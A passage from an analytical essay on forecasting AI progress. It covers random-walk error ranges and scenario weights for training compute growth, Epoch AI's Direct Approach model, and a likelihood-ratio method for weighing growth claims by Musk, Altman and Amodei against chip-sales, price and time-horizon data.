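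Forecasts based on short windows went wrong when the window included a change that couldn't be repeated, such as the move from a few chips to many, or when the last data point had too much influence on the trend. Long windows can mislead too. Cotra's January forecast and the 2026 panel both stayed close to the seven-month doubling time after newer measurements had shown a faster one. Reporting the growth rate over a second window would have revealed the problem in each case.

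Limits on inputs also caused errors on both sides. Anyone who extended OpenAI's trend line ignored a limit on spending, even though they could have estimated to within a few years when spending would reach it. Those who argued for a slowdown put a date on a limit that nobody outside the companies could measure. The difference is whether the forecaster has figures for both the current level of the input and its ceiling.

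Caution hurt forecasts most when forecasters used it to discount a measured growth rate. Cotra had a plausible reason for reducing 1.7x a year to between 1.2x and 1.4x, but did not check it against the faster rates available for other tasks. Over ten years, the difference between 1.7x and 1.3x compounds to a factor of about 15. The superforecasters assumed that rapid growth in spending had to end soon.

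*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks on which AI already has some competence but badly for tasks it can't yet do at all, even when the trend is well measured. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that AI would take a century or more to reach it. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics. For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources the human brain uses, much as Cotra did in 2020. That method can suggest how far AI has to go, but forecasters still need a growth rate to turn that distance into a date.

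## Turning one growth rate into a range that widens with time

Past growth assumptions have been wrong in both directions, so a long-run forecast needs several possible rates, each with its own probability. Replacing them with a single average rate gives the wrong average outcome when growth compounds.

### Why an average rate understates the average outcome

Suppose a quantity will grow either 2x or 5x per year for ten years, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. It will end up at about 1,000 times or 9.8 million times its starting value, so the average outcome is about 4.9 million times. The average of the two growth rates is 3.5x per year, which compounds to only 276,000 times. Averaging the rates in orders of magnitude gives 3.2x per year, which compounds to 100,000 times.

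The gap arises because compounding adds far more in the fast case than it takes away in the slow one. Economists meet the same problem when they value money in the distant future. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) considers a payment of $1,000 in 200 years, with an interest rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At the average rate of 4%, the payment is worth 34 cents today. Averaging its values at the two possible rates instead gives $68, which is 200 times as much.

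This large effect depends on the rate persisting. If a new coin toss each year chose between 2x and 5x growth, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the average outcome would be 3.5^10, or about 276,000. AI growth rates have tended to last for years at a time, so a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should treat most of that uncertainty as persisting from year to year.

The average outcome is also a poor guide to what is likely. In the example, it grows 3.5x in the first year, 4.1x in the second and almost 5x in the tenth, because the fast case eventually accounts for nearly all of it. The average matters for anything proportional to the quantity, such as the expected cost of a commitment to supply chips. For most other purposes, the median and a range are more useful.

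### The random-walk method

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a simple way to calculate such a range. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, and the same equation works for a quantity that grows:

log Q next year = log Q this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the growth rate in OOMs per year. The shock is a random amount that averages zero, and its standard deviation, K, measures how much growth varies from year to year. Suppose a quantity grows by 2.8x, 8.9x, 5x, 3.2x, 7.9x and 5x in six successive years. In OOMs, these are 0.45, 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.70. Their average is 0.70, or 5x per year, and their standard deviation is 0.20.

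The central forecast simply extends the drift. If the forecaster estimated it from m yearly changes, the variance of the error after t years is

K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock has a variance of K², and since the shocks are independent, their variances add up to K²t. The t²/m term comes from not knowing the true growth rate. The estimated rate is an average of m changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same error in the rate every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large.

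With K = 0.2 OOM and m = 6, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from the estimated rate | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.22 OOM | 1.6x |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.33 OOM | 2.1x |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.61 OOM | 4.0x |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 1.03 OOM | 11x |

At 5x per year, the central forecast after ten years is 9.8-million-fold growth. The range within one standard deviation is about 900,000-fold to 105-million-fold, which corresponds to a much narrower range of steady annual growth, from 3.9x to 6.3x. Uncertainty about the growth rate becomes the bigger source of error once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back, which in this case happens after six years.

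A longer window would help if growth had been steady throughout. Twelve years of data would cut the ten-year factor from 11 to about 7. But older data may reflect a different trend, such as the slow growth in training compute before 2012. The drift estimate also depends only on the two end values, because averaging the yearly changes amounts to subtracting the first logarithm from the last and dividing by m. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that the estimate is very sensitive to how much history is used.

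A straight line fitted to logarithms gives a much narrower range than a random walk because it treats each departure from the trend as temporary. In a random walk, a year of slow growth lowers the starting point for every later year. This seems more realistic for training compute, since a developer that delays a data centre doesn't usually build two the next year to catch up.

### How well it works on past technologies

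Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to solar modules and Japanese beer. They picked a past date, estimated the drift from the latest six years of costs up to then, and compared the forecast with actual later costs. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts reached, roughly as the formula predicts.

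But the average squared error was about twice what the formula gives. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks tend to persist, so another good year is more likely after an unusually good one. They could match the errors by adding a single number for this persistence, the same for all the technologies.

There is a further correction for short windows, because K is itself an estimate. With six yearly changes, the error follows a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. The effect on a 90% range for the ten-year example is large:

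| Version | Error factor either way | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| K known exactly, independent shocks | 50x | 3.4x to 7.4x |
| K estimated from six changes | 120x | 3.1x to 8.1x |
| K estimated, with persistent shocks | 530x | 2.7x to 9.4x |

The last row is approximate because the formula for persistent shocks is less accurate for such short windows, but it is still a better guide than the first row for a forecaster with six years of data.

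Even that range could be too narrow for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3x per year and had a K of 0.36 OOM. Extending their two fitted curves to 5x per year gives a K of 0.31 or 0.54, depending on the curve, so the 0.2 in the example may be too low. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and training compute isn't a unit cost. Still, a forecaster who finds a very small K in a few years of AI data should be suspicious of it.

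The sample also favours steady trends, because Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Forecasters cannot know in advance which technologies this filter would remove.

### When the underlying rate changes

The method assumes that drift and volatility stay the same. Farmer and Lafond's data contain some breaks in trend, but these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Training compute is more likely to break from its trend because much of its growth comes from rising budgets, which can't rise forever.

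Suppose growth falls from 5x per year to the 1.49x that price-performance alone would provide. Each year at the lower rate then falls short by 0.53 OOM, more than two and a half times the K in the example. In the random walk, shocks go both ways, so six such years in a row look almost impossible. If growth is 5x for four years and 1.49x for the next six, the ten-year total is about 3.8 OOMs instead of 7. The simplest version of the formula puts the chance of a shortfall that large at about one in 900, but the limits on spending make it quite likely.

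Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of error in forecasts of this kind: random shocks, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and uncertainty about whether the process that produced the data will continue. The random-walk formula accounts only for shocks and error in the estimated drift. For one common family of forecasting models, intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only 71% to 87%.

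A chart in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives a range of dates for when AI might reach a one-month time horizon, based on 10,000 random variations of the data. METR warned that this range leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about how well its tasks represent real work, which together made up most of METR's uncertainty.

More data from the old period can't show how likely a change is, so the forecaster has to write down scenarios and judge their probabilities. These three start at the end of 2026:

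| Case | Growth in training compute | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5x for four years, then 1.49x for six | 3.8 OOMs, or 6,800x |
| Steady | 5x for ten years | 7.0 OOMs, or 9.8 million x |
| Fast | 6x for ten years | 7.8 OOMs, or 60 million x |

The 6x rate is the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth since 2020. The growth rate in the slow case changes after 2030 because Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

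"Slow" is relative here, since the schedule built earlier from inputs reaches only about 620x over the same ten years. Under that schedule, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about 3 × 10^27 calculations, and four years of 5x annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10^30. There might be enough chips for that, since Epoch AI thought chip supply would allow between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 in 2030. But it is ten times what Epoch AI considered feasible after allowing for power and other limits.

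Moving the slowdown one year earlier divides the total by about 3.4. If growth slowed after two years instead of four, the total would be about 600x, almost the same as in the schedule. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown between 2027 and 2029.

Growth may also slow early because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next, so longer projects delay the whole sequence. In Epoch's example, OpenAI's stock of computing power was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2x per year. At that pace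 a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to about 2035, which reduces average growth to roughly 1.5x per year.

Spending hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, though companies may be paying for capacity they ordered years ago.

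Cost makes the steady and fast cases look much less likely. If the largest run costs $500 million in 2026 and price-performance keeps improving 1.49x per year, a run in 2036 would cost about $90 trillion in the steady case, most of the world's current yearly output, and about $560 trillion in the fast case. Either case would require AI to enlarge the economy enormously or make chips much cheaper than the trend implies. In the slow case, the cost levels off at about $63 billion.

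### Combining the scenarios

Combining the cases into a single range also requires a weight for each case. The weights below are illustrative, not estimates. Each case has a standard deviation of 1.03 OOMs around its centre, which is the value the simple formula gives after ten years.

| Weights (slow / steady / fast) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than a millionfold rise |
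|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 180x | 15,000x | 83 million x | 19% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 260x | 63,000x | 275 million x | 36% |
| 40% / 45% / 15% | 450x | 1.5 million x | 500 million x | 53% |

The cost check favours something like the top row, or even more weight on the slow case.

Between the top and bottom rows, the median rises a hundredfold, while the 95th percentile rises only sixfold and the 5th percentile less than threefold. The median rises so much because the slow case is far from the other two, and the median crosses that gap as the slow case's weight drops below half. In the bottom row the median is 1.5 million, well above the centre of the slow case and well below that of the steady one. A reader would learn more from the separate scenarios than from that median.

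Changing the weight on the fast case, by contrast, hardly moves the median in the middle row but shifts the 95th percentile a lot. Moving the fast case's 10% to the steady case lowers the 95th percentile from 275 million to 150 million. Doubling it to 20%, at the steady case's expense, raises the 95th percentile to about 450 million. A rough split between steady and fast growth is therefore good enough when planning for a typical outcome, but not for an extreme one.

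The average is nearly useless here. In the top row it is about 75 million, or 5,000 times the median, and almost all of it comes from cases with a combined weight of 20%.

### What slower compute would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer one way to convert scenarios for training compute into forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Developers find those algorithms by running experiments that also need chips, so a chip shortage slows both algorithmic progress and the growth of training compute. If the growth rate of research compute, in OOMs per year, halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

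They then applied OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date for 80% success by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slow period. For the same reason, a change in growth regime affects a ten-year forecast much more than a two-year one.

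If horizon growth slowed in full proportion to compute growth, a fall in compute growth from 5x to 1.49x would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to about 17 months. In the earlier schedule, software slows less than compute, and the horizon still doubles about every nine months after 2030.

There is little evidence for a strict proportion. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute along roughly similar lines on a logarithmic chart, though they levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The forecasting model also leaves out research labour, so in it, AI that makes researchers more productive can't offset a shortage of chips. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, the delays it projects are probably too long if AI keeps helping researchers.

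Past data can't show whether growth in time horizons depends on compute or on something else that changes with time, because compute and time horizons have both grown fairly smoothly since 2019. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found a similar problem in data on 51 products and technologies. Forecasts based on cumulative production did about as well as forecasts based on the passage of time, because production had usually grown at a steady rate. A real slowdown in compute growth would therefore be far more informative than another year of the old trend.

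### Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that puts ranges on several growth rates at once. It forecasts when developers could train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of its inputs are now badly out of date, but its structure is still useful.

The model draws a random value for each uncertain input, then works forward year by year. It multiplies spending by the computing power a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. If effective compute exceeds a randomly drawn requirement, transformative AI has arrived in that run. After many runs, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

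For algorithms, the baseline is 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or 2.5x, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 (1.8x to 6x). This rate comes from computer vision, so the model multiplies it by an uncertain domain transfer multiplier to allow for faster or slower progress in the kind of AI that matters here. Epoch AI polled its staff to set this multiplier. The model's appendix gives it a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval of about 0.36 to 1.24. Using both medians gives about 0.27 OOM per year, or 1.8x.

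Later measurements for language models were higher. Matching the commonly cited figure of 3x per year would require a multiplier of 1.2, near the top of that interval, and matching 10x would require 2.5. The computer vision data were reasonable, but the staff's guess about how to apply them to language models moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

The model also has ceilings. Algorithms can improve only up to a randomly drawn limit, and a single training run can cost only so much of world output. The 80% interval for the spending cap was 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the size of the economy in 2023. Growth slows gradually on the way to each ceiling:

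limited value = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited value / limit))

When the unlimited value equals the limit, the formula gives 63% of the limit. A forecaster who is uncertain when the growth rate will change can use the formula to avoid a sudden drop from one rate to another.

The results are lopsided. The median arrival date was 2029, the 10th percentile was 2025, and the 90th percentile was 2084. Fast-growth runs meet the requirement within a few years, while slow-growth runs approach a ceiling first and may never meet it. Epoch AI warned that this type of model can overstate the chance of very late dates because it leaves out how progress in one area, such as algorithms, can attract more investment in another.

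Hadshar showed how much the growth inputs matter by putting other people's forecasts into the same model. With the default inputs of the time, the median date was 2036. Experts' forecasts for spending and algorithms moved it to 2052, and superforecasters' moved it to 2065. The growth rate of spending made the biggest difference, closely followed by that of algorithms. Epoch AI raised both rates in October 2023, which probably explains most of the median's later move from 2036 to 2029.

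The comparison also showed that intervals on the inputs don't cover all the uncertainty. With superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With experts' inputs, the model gave 65%, but the experts gave 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by a jump in world output, which is stricter than being able to train it, but most of these forecasters evidently didn't believe the model's account of how compute leads to such a jump. A forecast that combines scenarios should likewise reserve some probability for all of them being wrong.

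### The record a forecaster should keep

Epoch AI kept a dated log of its changes to the model. The October 2023 entry, for example, gives the old intervals for spending and algorithms and explains that Epoch AI had decided to rely on all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. Readers can therefore see when the forecast changed and that new reasoning about the data was the cause. Such records can easily become inconsistent, however. The appendix still lists an older baseline of 0.55 OOM per year, while the main text gives 0.4.

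A forecaster should write down every choice that affects the result, along with the observation that would change it. For the training-compute example, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Current choice | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Calculations used in the largest training run | Developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate it |
| Starting value | 3 × 10^27 at the end of 2026, from the schedule | A credible estimate for a newer run differs by more than a factor of two |
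| Window | 2020 to mid-2025 | New runs show a different rate for two years |
| Volatility | K = 0.2 OOM (illustrative) | Two successive yearly changes differ from the trend by more than 0.4 OOM |
| Rate, 2027 to 2030 | 5x, or 6x in the fast case | Construction plans show too little capacity for runs of that size |
| Rate after 2030 | 1.49x, 5x or 6x | Price-performance changes pace, or spending plans for 2031 rise or fall sharply |
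| Weights | 80% slow, 15% steady, 5% fast (illustrative) | AI revenue grows fast enough to pay for much larger runs, or investors withdraw |

Based on this record, forecasters can't use training compute to tell the slow case from the steady one before 2031, because it grows 5x in both until then. In the meantime, they should adjust the weights using construction, revenue and spending plans.

Once the paths separate, the forecaster can multiply each case's weight by how likely the observed growth was under that case, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose someone starts 2031 with weights of 40%, 45% and 15% on the slow, steady and fast cases, and training compute grows only 2x that year. With K = 0.2, the weights become 82%, 16% and 2%. With K = 0.4, they become 52%, 38% and 10%, because a single year of low growth is then much less surprising in the steady case. The forecaster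 should therefore record K before the result comes in.

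## How much weight a public remark should get

A forecaster who has weighted a range of growth rates can treat a public remark like any other observation. How far the remark should move the weights depends on how much more likely the speaker was to make it if it is true than if it is false.

### The likelihood test

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the time horizon will grow 10x or more next year. The head of an AI company then says that AI gets ten times better every year. The forecaster guesses that this person would say so with 90% probability if growth really were that fast, and with 70% probability if it weren't, since company heads tend to be optimistic. In 100 such situations, growth is fast in 20, which produce the remark 18 times, and slower in 80, which produce it 56 times. The remark is therefore true in 18 cases out of 74:

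(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 24%

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.70 or about 1.3, gives odds of 0.32, which is again a 24% chance. The ratio would have to be 4 to bring the forecaster to an even chance.

The effect on the whole range is just as small. Suppose the forecaster puts 40% on growth below 5x, 40% on 5x to 10x and 20% on anything faster. After the remark, these become 38%, 38% and 24%. If the probability between 5x and 10x is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median moves from about 5.9x to 6.2x.

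If the same person had been asked about progress and had not claimed tenfold growth, that would have been more informative than the claim. The 20% would have dropped to 8%, because optimists rarely hold back such claims.

The 70% is the hard number to estimate, and the best guide to it is what the speaker said in years when growth was slower. Repeating the remark shouldn't count as new evidence. Someone who heard it ten times and counted it each time would go from 20% to 76%, though the speaker had only kept the same opinion. A remark based on a chart the forecaster has already used shouldn't count again either.

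### Which measures grow tenfold a year?

The forecaster needs to know what would make a remark true before judging how likely it is to be true. The table compares Musk's "10 times better per year" with five measures, using the latest figures from Epoch AI and METR.

| Measure | Measured growth | Time to grow tenfold | Fits 10x per year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 10x recently, 6.9x since 2023 | 1 to 1.2 years | Yes, recently |
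| ECI | 14 points a year | Undefined | Can't express it |
| Training compute | 5x (4x to 6x) | 1.4 years | No |
| Newly sold computing power | 2.5x | 2.5 years | No |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49x (1.36x to 1.66x) | 5.8 years | No |

Growth in the time horizon fits Musk's October 2024 remark well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months after the remark, had a horizon of an hour, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week. That is growth of roughly 8x per year, though the set of tasks changed along the way.

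How much credit he should get for this is less clear. METR published its first time horizons five months after he spoke, so he can't have been quoting them. On METR's enlarged task set, the horizon had risen only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later. Most of the fast growth came with reasoning models, and OpenAI had released the first of those just a month before he spoke. He may have foreseen the faster growth, or his figure may have happened to match a measure METR published later.

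The second possibility is quite likely because the remark could match so many measures. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month, which would be 4,096x if it continued for a year. With growth rates ranging from 1.49x to 4,096x, some measure was always going to be near 10x. A forecaster who picks the measure after seeing the data should give the match little weight.

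Even the measure that fits is narrower than "AI gets better". METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam compared benchmark results with figures from inside two companies. From benchmark scores, he reconstructed an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam lists some objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate however good the model was.

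### What "the foreseeable future" would require

In January 2026 Musk said the tenfold growth would continue for the foreseeable future. Past data can't confirm that prediction, and the numbers soon become strange. Starting from 40 hours now, tenfold annual growth gives 40,000 hours after three years, or about 20 years of one person's work, and about 2,000 years of work after five.

In the schedule built earlier from inputs, the horizon doubles with every half an order of magnitude of effective compute. Roughly, then, a horizon that grows 10x a year needs effective compute to grow about 46x a year. Any of that growth that doesn't come from training compute has to come from software.

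| Period | Training compute | Software progress in the schedule | Software progress needed | How much faster software must improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5x | 4.3x | 13x | 1.8 times |
| 2028 to 2030 | 2.5x | 3.7x | 18x | 2.2 times |
| From 2031 | 1.5x | 3x | 31x | 3.1 times |

(The last column compares growth in OOMs.)

These speed-ups aren't absurd, since Cotra inferred that software at Anthropic is already improving two to three times as fast as it would without AI's help. But the remark is right only if the frontier speed-up lasts and keeps growing, and METR estimates a 1.4-fold acceleration of capability for all developers together.

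A rising ECI slope at several companies would be good evidence for the "foreseeable future" claim, as would a measured increase in software progress that continued after compute growth had slowed. Chip orders and power contracts for 2029 and later would also help if they were large enough to keep training compute growing 5x a year, though Epoch AI thinks accelerating the chip build-out that much would need "dramatic economic changes". Musk repeating the figure in another interview would add almost no support.

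### A remark that can be settled: tenfold every six months

Musk has also made a claim about the growth of something people measure. According to New Atlas, he said while answering questions at Bosch Connected World, an industry conference, in early 2024 that the computing power being switched on for AI seemed to be growing "by a factor of 10 every six months". He added that this obviously couldn't go on forever.

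Tenfold every six months is 100x per year. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk on the Future of AI, Self-Driving Cars* prints the same wording, but Bizcommunity quotes Musk as saying that computing power "seems to be doubling every six months", which is 4x per year. Someone who read only the Bizcommunity version would have recorded an annual growth factor 25 times smaller, so it is worth looking for a recording or at least a second report.

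Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips since 2023 and of the performance a dollar bought. Multiplying the two gives the computing power sold in each quarter:

| Period | Rise in quarterly sales of computing power | Rise at tenfold every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 2.1x | 10x |
| First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 3.2x | 100x |
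| First quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 6.6x | 3,200x |

The claim was wrong when he made it. Sales had about doubled in the previous half-year, so the misquotation was nearly right. The largest half-year rise in the data was threefold, in 2023. A forecast that extended his rate to the end of 2025 would have been too high by a factor of almost 500.

Installation delays and errors in the sales estimates probably don't explain the gap between Musk's tenfold increase and the doubling in deliveries. Musk spoke of compute "coming online", whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered and ready to install, which may wait months for a building or a power connection. But a constant delay doesn't change a growth rate. The number of chips switched on could have increased tenfold while deliveries doubled only if companies had left most of the earlier deliveries in storage. The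 sales estimates are also uncertain, typically by about 1.5x either way. If the first quarter in the table were 1.5x too high and the last 1.5x too low, the rise in that half-year would be 4.6x, which is still less than half the increase Musk described.

His own building projects didn't grow that fast either. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, the data centre his AI company built in Memphis, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. That doubling in five and a half months was among the quickest expansions anywhere.

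There is some evidence that he meant the remark as a forecast as well as a description of the present, which makes it fairer to judge it against later years. *How fast AI is moving* (2026), an anonymous blog post, quotes him without a date as expecting "almost a 100x improvement per year, at least for the next few years". The source is weak, and the post calls him only "slightly optimistic", since frontier training runs had grown 4x to 5x a year. But over two years, 100x a year compounds to 10,000x, and 5x a year to 25x.

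In the same session Musk predicted that in 2025 there wouldn't be enough electricity to run all the chips. Electricity supply is a real constraint, but sales figures can't settle whether he was right, because they would include any chips sitting unpowered in a warehouse.

The compute claim matters more for the likelihood test than its subject suggests, because Musk said growth was tenfold every six months when it was nowhere near that. That makes the 70% in the example look about right for him, or even a little low.

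### Altman's tenfold fall against the price data

Altman's claim that the cost of a given level of AI falls about 10x every year held up better. Epoch AI tested a very similar claim on six benchmarks. The researchers picked scores that had set a record and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one, up to February 2025, the month of Altman's essay. Prices fell between 9x and 900x per year, with a median of 50x. When the researchers excluded data from before 2024, the median rose to 200x.

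A range that wide needs explaining, and three of the price series go a long way towards it.

| Level held fixed | First price per million tokens | Last price | Time between | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on short programming problems | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | 9x |
| GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 40x |
| GPT-4o on the same science questions | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 900x |

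All three series end with the same model, Microsoft's small and cheap Phi 4, in December 2024. The rates differ because the starting prices and dates differ. A new level of ability is at first available only from an expensive model, and its price falls sharply when a small model catches up. If that happens within months, converting the fall to a yearly rate gives a very large figure. The 900x yearly rate comes from a 62-fold drop over seven months. Another year at that pace would have taken the price to about a hundredth of a cent per million tokens.

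Gundlach and colleagues found lower rates in newer data, with falls of 5x to 10x per year from April 2024 to late 2025. They suggest three reasons for the difference. They measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which includes the long reasoning that newer models write out, rather than the price per token. Their data also don't cover the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Finally, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

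They also found that how fast prices fall depends on how hard the task is. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest band fell 31x per year, and in the lowest band 1.7x. They had only 21 price observations for coding, too few to be sure that prices fell at all. Distillation probably helps most in the highest band, where there is a large, expensive model to copy, and less in the lowest, where small models were already good enough.

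Prices fall more slowly still by other measures, mostly because those measures hold less constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is only a 1.9x and 1.6x fall per year, respectively. But an economy model in 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, so a buyer who needed only the performance of the 2023 model would have saved more.

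Altman's 10x was therefore well below what the best data showed when he wrote, and it is at the top of the range in later data. That is a good result for a rule of thumb. It also counts in his favour that he didn't base the rule on the much more dramatic figure in his own example, a 150-fold fall.

Prices could fall more slowly from here, because some causes of the decline can't repeat indefinitely. A seller whose costs are a fifth of the price can cut the price fourfold and still make a small profit, but only once. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, says competition from open models has squeezed margins, and doubts that quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits) can keep delivering savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about 3x per year. Multiplying that by price-performance growth of 1.49x gives about 4.5x per year. Altman's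 remark adds little for a forecaster who works from these figures directly.

### What to ask about the speaker

Company leaders see models months before release, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relied heavily on models the public had never used. A leader who has tried the next model has useful information about the next six months but very little about 2032, so this access should add much more weight to a near-term remark than to a claim about the foreseeable future.

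Financial interest affects the other side of the ratio by making the speaker more likely to make a statement if it is false. Musk and Altman both run companies that need investors to believe in fast progress. Financial interest can also favour understatement or silence. A company whose safety rules take effect at a certain pace of progress has a reason to report a pace just below that threshold, and a company worried about competitors has a reason to say as little as possible.

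Whether the figure changes when events do is a better test than motive. Musk said tenfold every six months about computing power in early 2024, tenfold per year about AI in general in October 2024, and tenfold per year again in January 2026. Over that time, growth in chip sales fell from about 6x per year to 2.5x, and growth in the time horizon sped up. He may just use "ten times" to mean "a lot". Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration, by contrast, rose from at least 1.5x to about 1.7x from one system card to the next, which suggests that it is probably based on evidence.

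A public remark's weight should depend mostly on how accurate the speaker has been on similar claims. Dario Amodei's best-known prediction is a useful case because it had a threshold and a date. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, but he didn't specify whose code he meant.

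People still disagree about whether the prediction came true. By the end of September 2025, AI was writing nowhere near 90% of the world's code. In October, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt and others doubted that it held even across all of Anthropic, since the answer depends on whether one counts lines, finished changes or throwaway scripts.

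A firmer figure came a year later, when Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reported this share from the company's securities filing. On the narrowest reading of his remark, Amodei was right about the share and at most a year late. The six months he predicted could have been as many as eighteen, so a growth rate based on his remark could have been off by a factor of three in the exponent. Passing 90% also meant less than it seemed to, because Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development work in August.

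Musk's dates have been worse. He had expected full artificial general intelligence in 2029, but in April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than humans by the following year. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's tasks failed half the time at software work that takes a person five hours. Fortune (2024) called his forecasts "often premature", especially for things he is trying to sell, and cited self-driving cars, a Mars flight once due by 2024 and a pickup truck that came out more than two years late.

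These misses are all in the same direction, so a forecaster can correct for them by moving such a speaker's dates later, by more for Musk than for Amodei. The predicted events can still happen after the stated date, as the truck did come out and AI does write most of Anthropic's code.

### Which contrary evidence counts most

People often dismiss a remark like Musk's by pointing out that he sells AI. That is about the weakest reason available. From strongest to weakest, the evidence against a growth claim ranks roughly as follows:

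1. Direct measurement of the same quantity over the same period. The chip sales data are of this kind, and they settle the claim about compute whatever anybody thinks of Musk.
2. A limit that the claimed growth would soon hit, if both the current level and the ceiling are known. Training compute can't outgrow the stock of chips for long. This is strong evidence about how long a rate can last, and says little about next year.
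3. Measurement of the same quantity over another period or by another method. METR's older seven-month doubling time counts somewhat against 10x growth in the time horizon, but newer data have largely replaced it.
4. Measurement of a related quantity. Training compute grows 5x per year, not 10x, but capability has its own units and can rise faster than any single input.
5. The speaker's record on similar claims.
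6. Other people's forecasts. The 2022 and 2026 panels expected much slower progress than anyone has measured, so their disagreement with an optimist isn't worth much by itself.
7. General doubt about motives.

The last item ranks last because it gives the forecaster no information about the quantity. If a speaker would say "10x" no matter what, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the 20% stays at 20% rather than falling to 10%. A remark is evidence against its own content only if the speaker is likelier to make it when it's false, which is true of hardly anyone. Sceptics often make the mistake of treating a salesman's claim of fast growth as evidence of slow growth.

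An item on the list also stops mattering once a higher one is available. After the sales figures came in, Musk's record was no longer relevant to estimating how fast computing power had grown.

### When a remark deserves more weight

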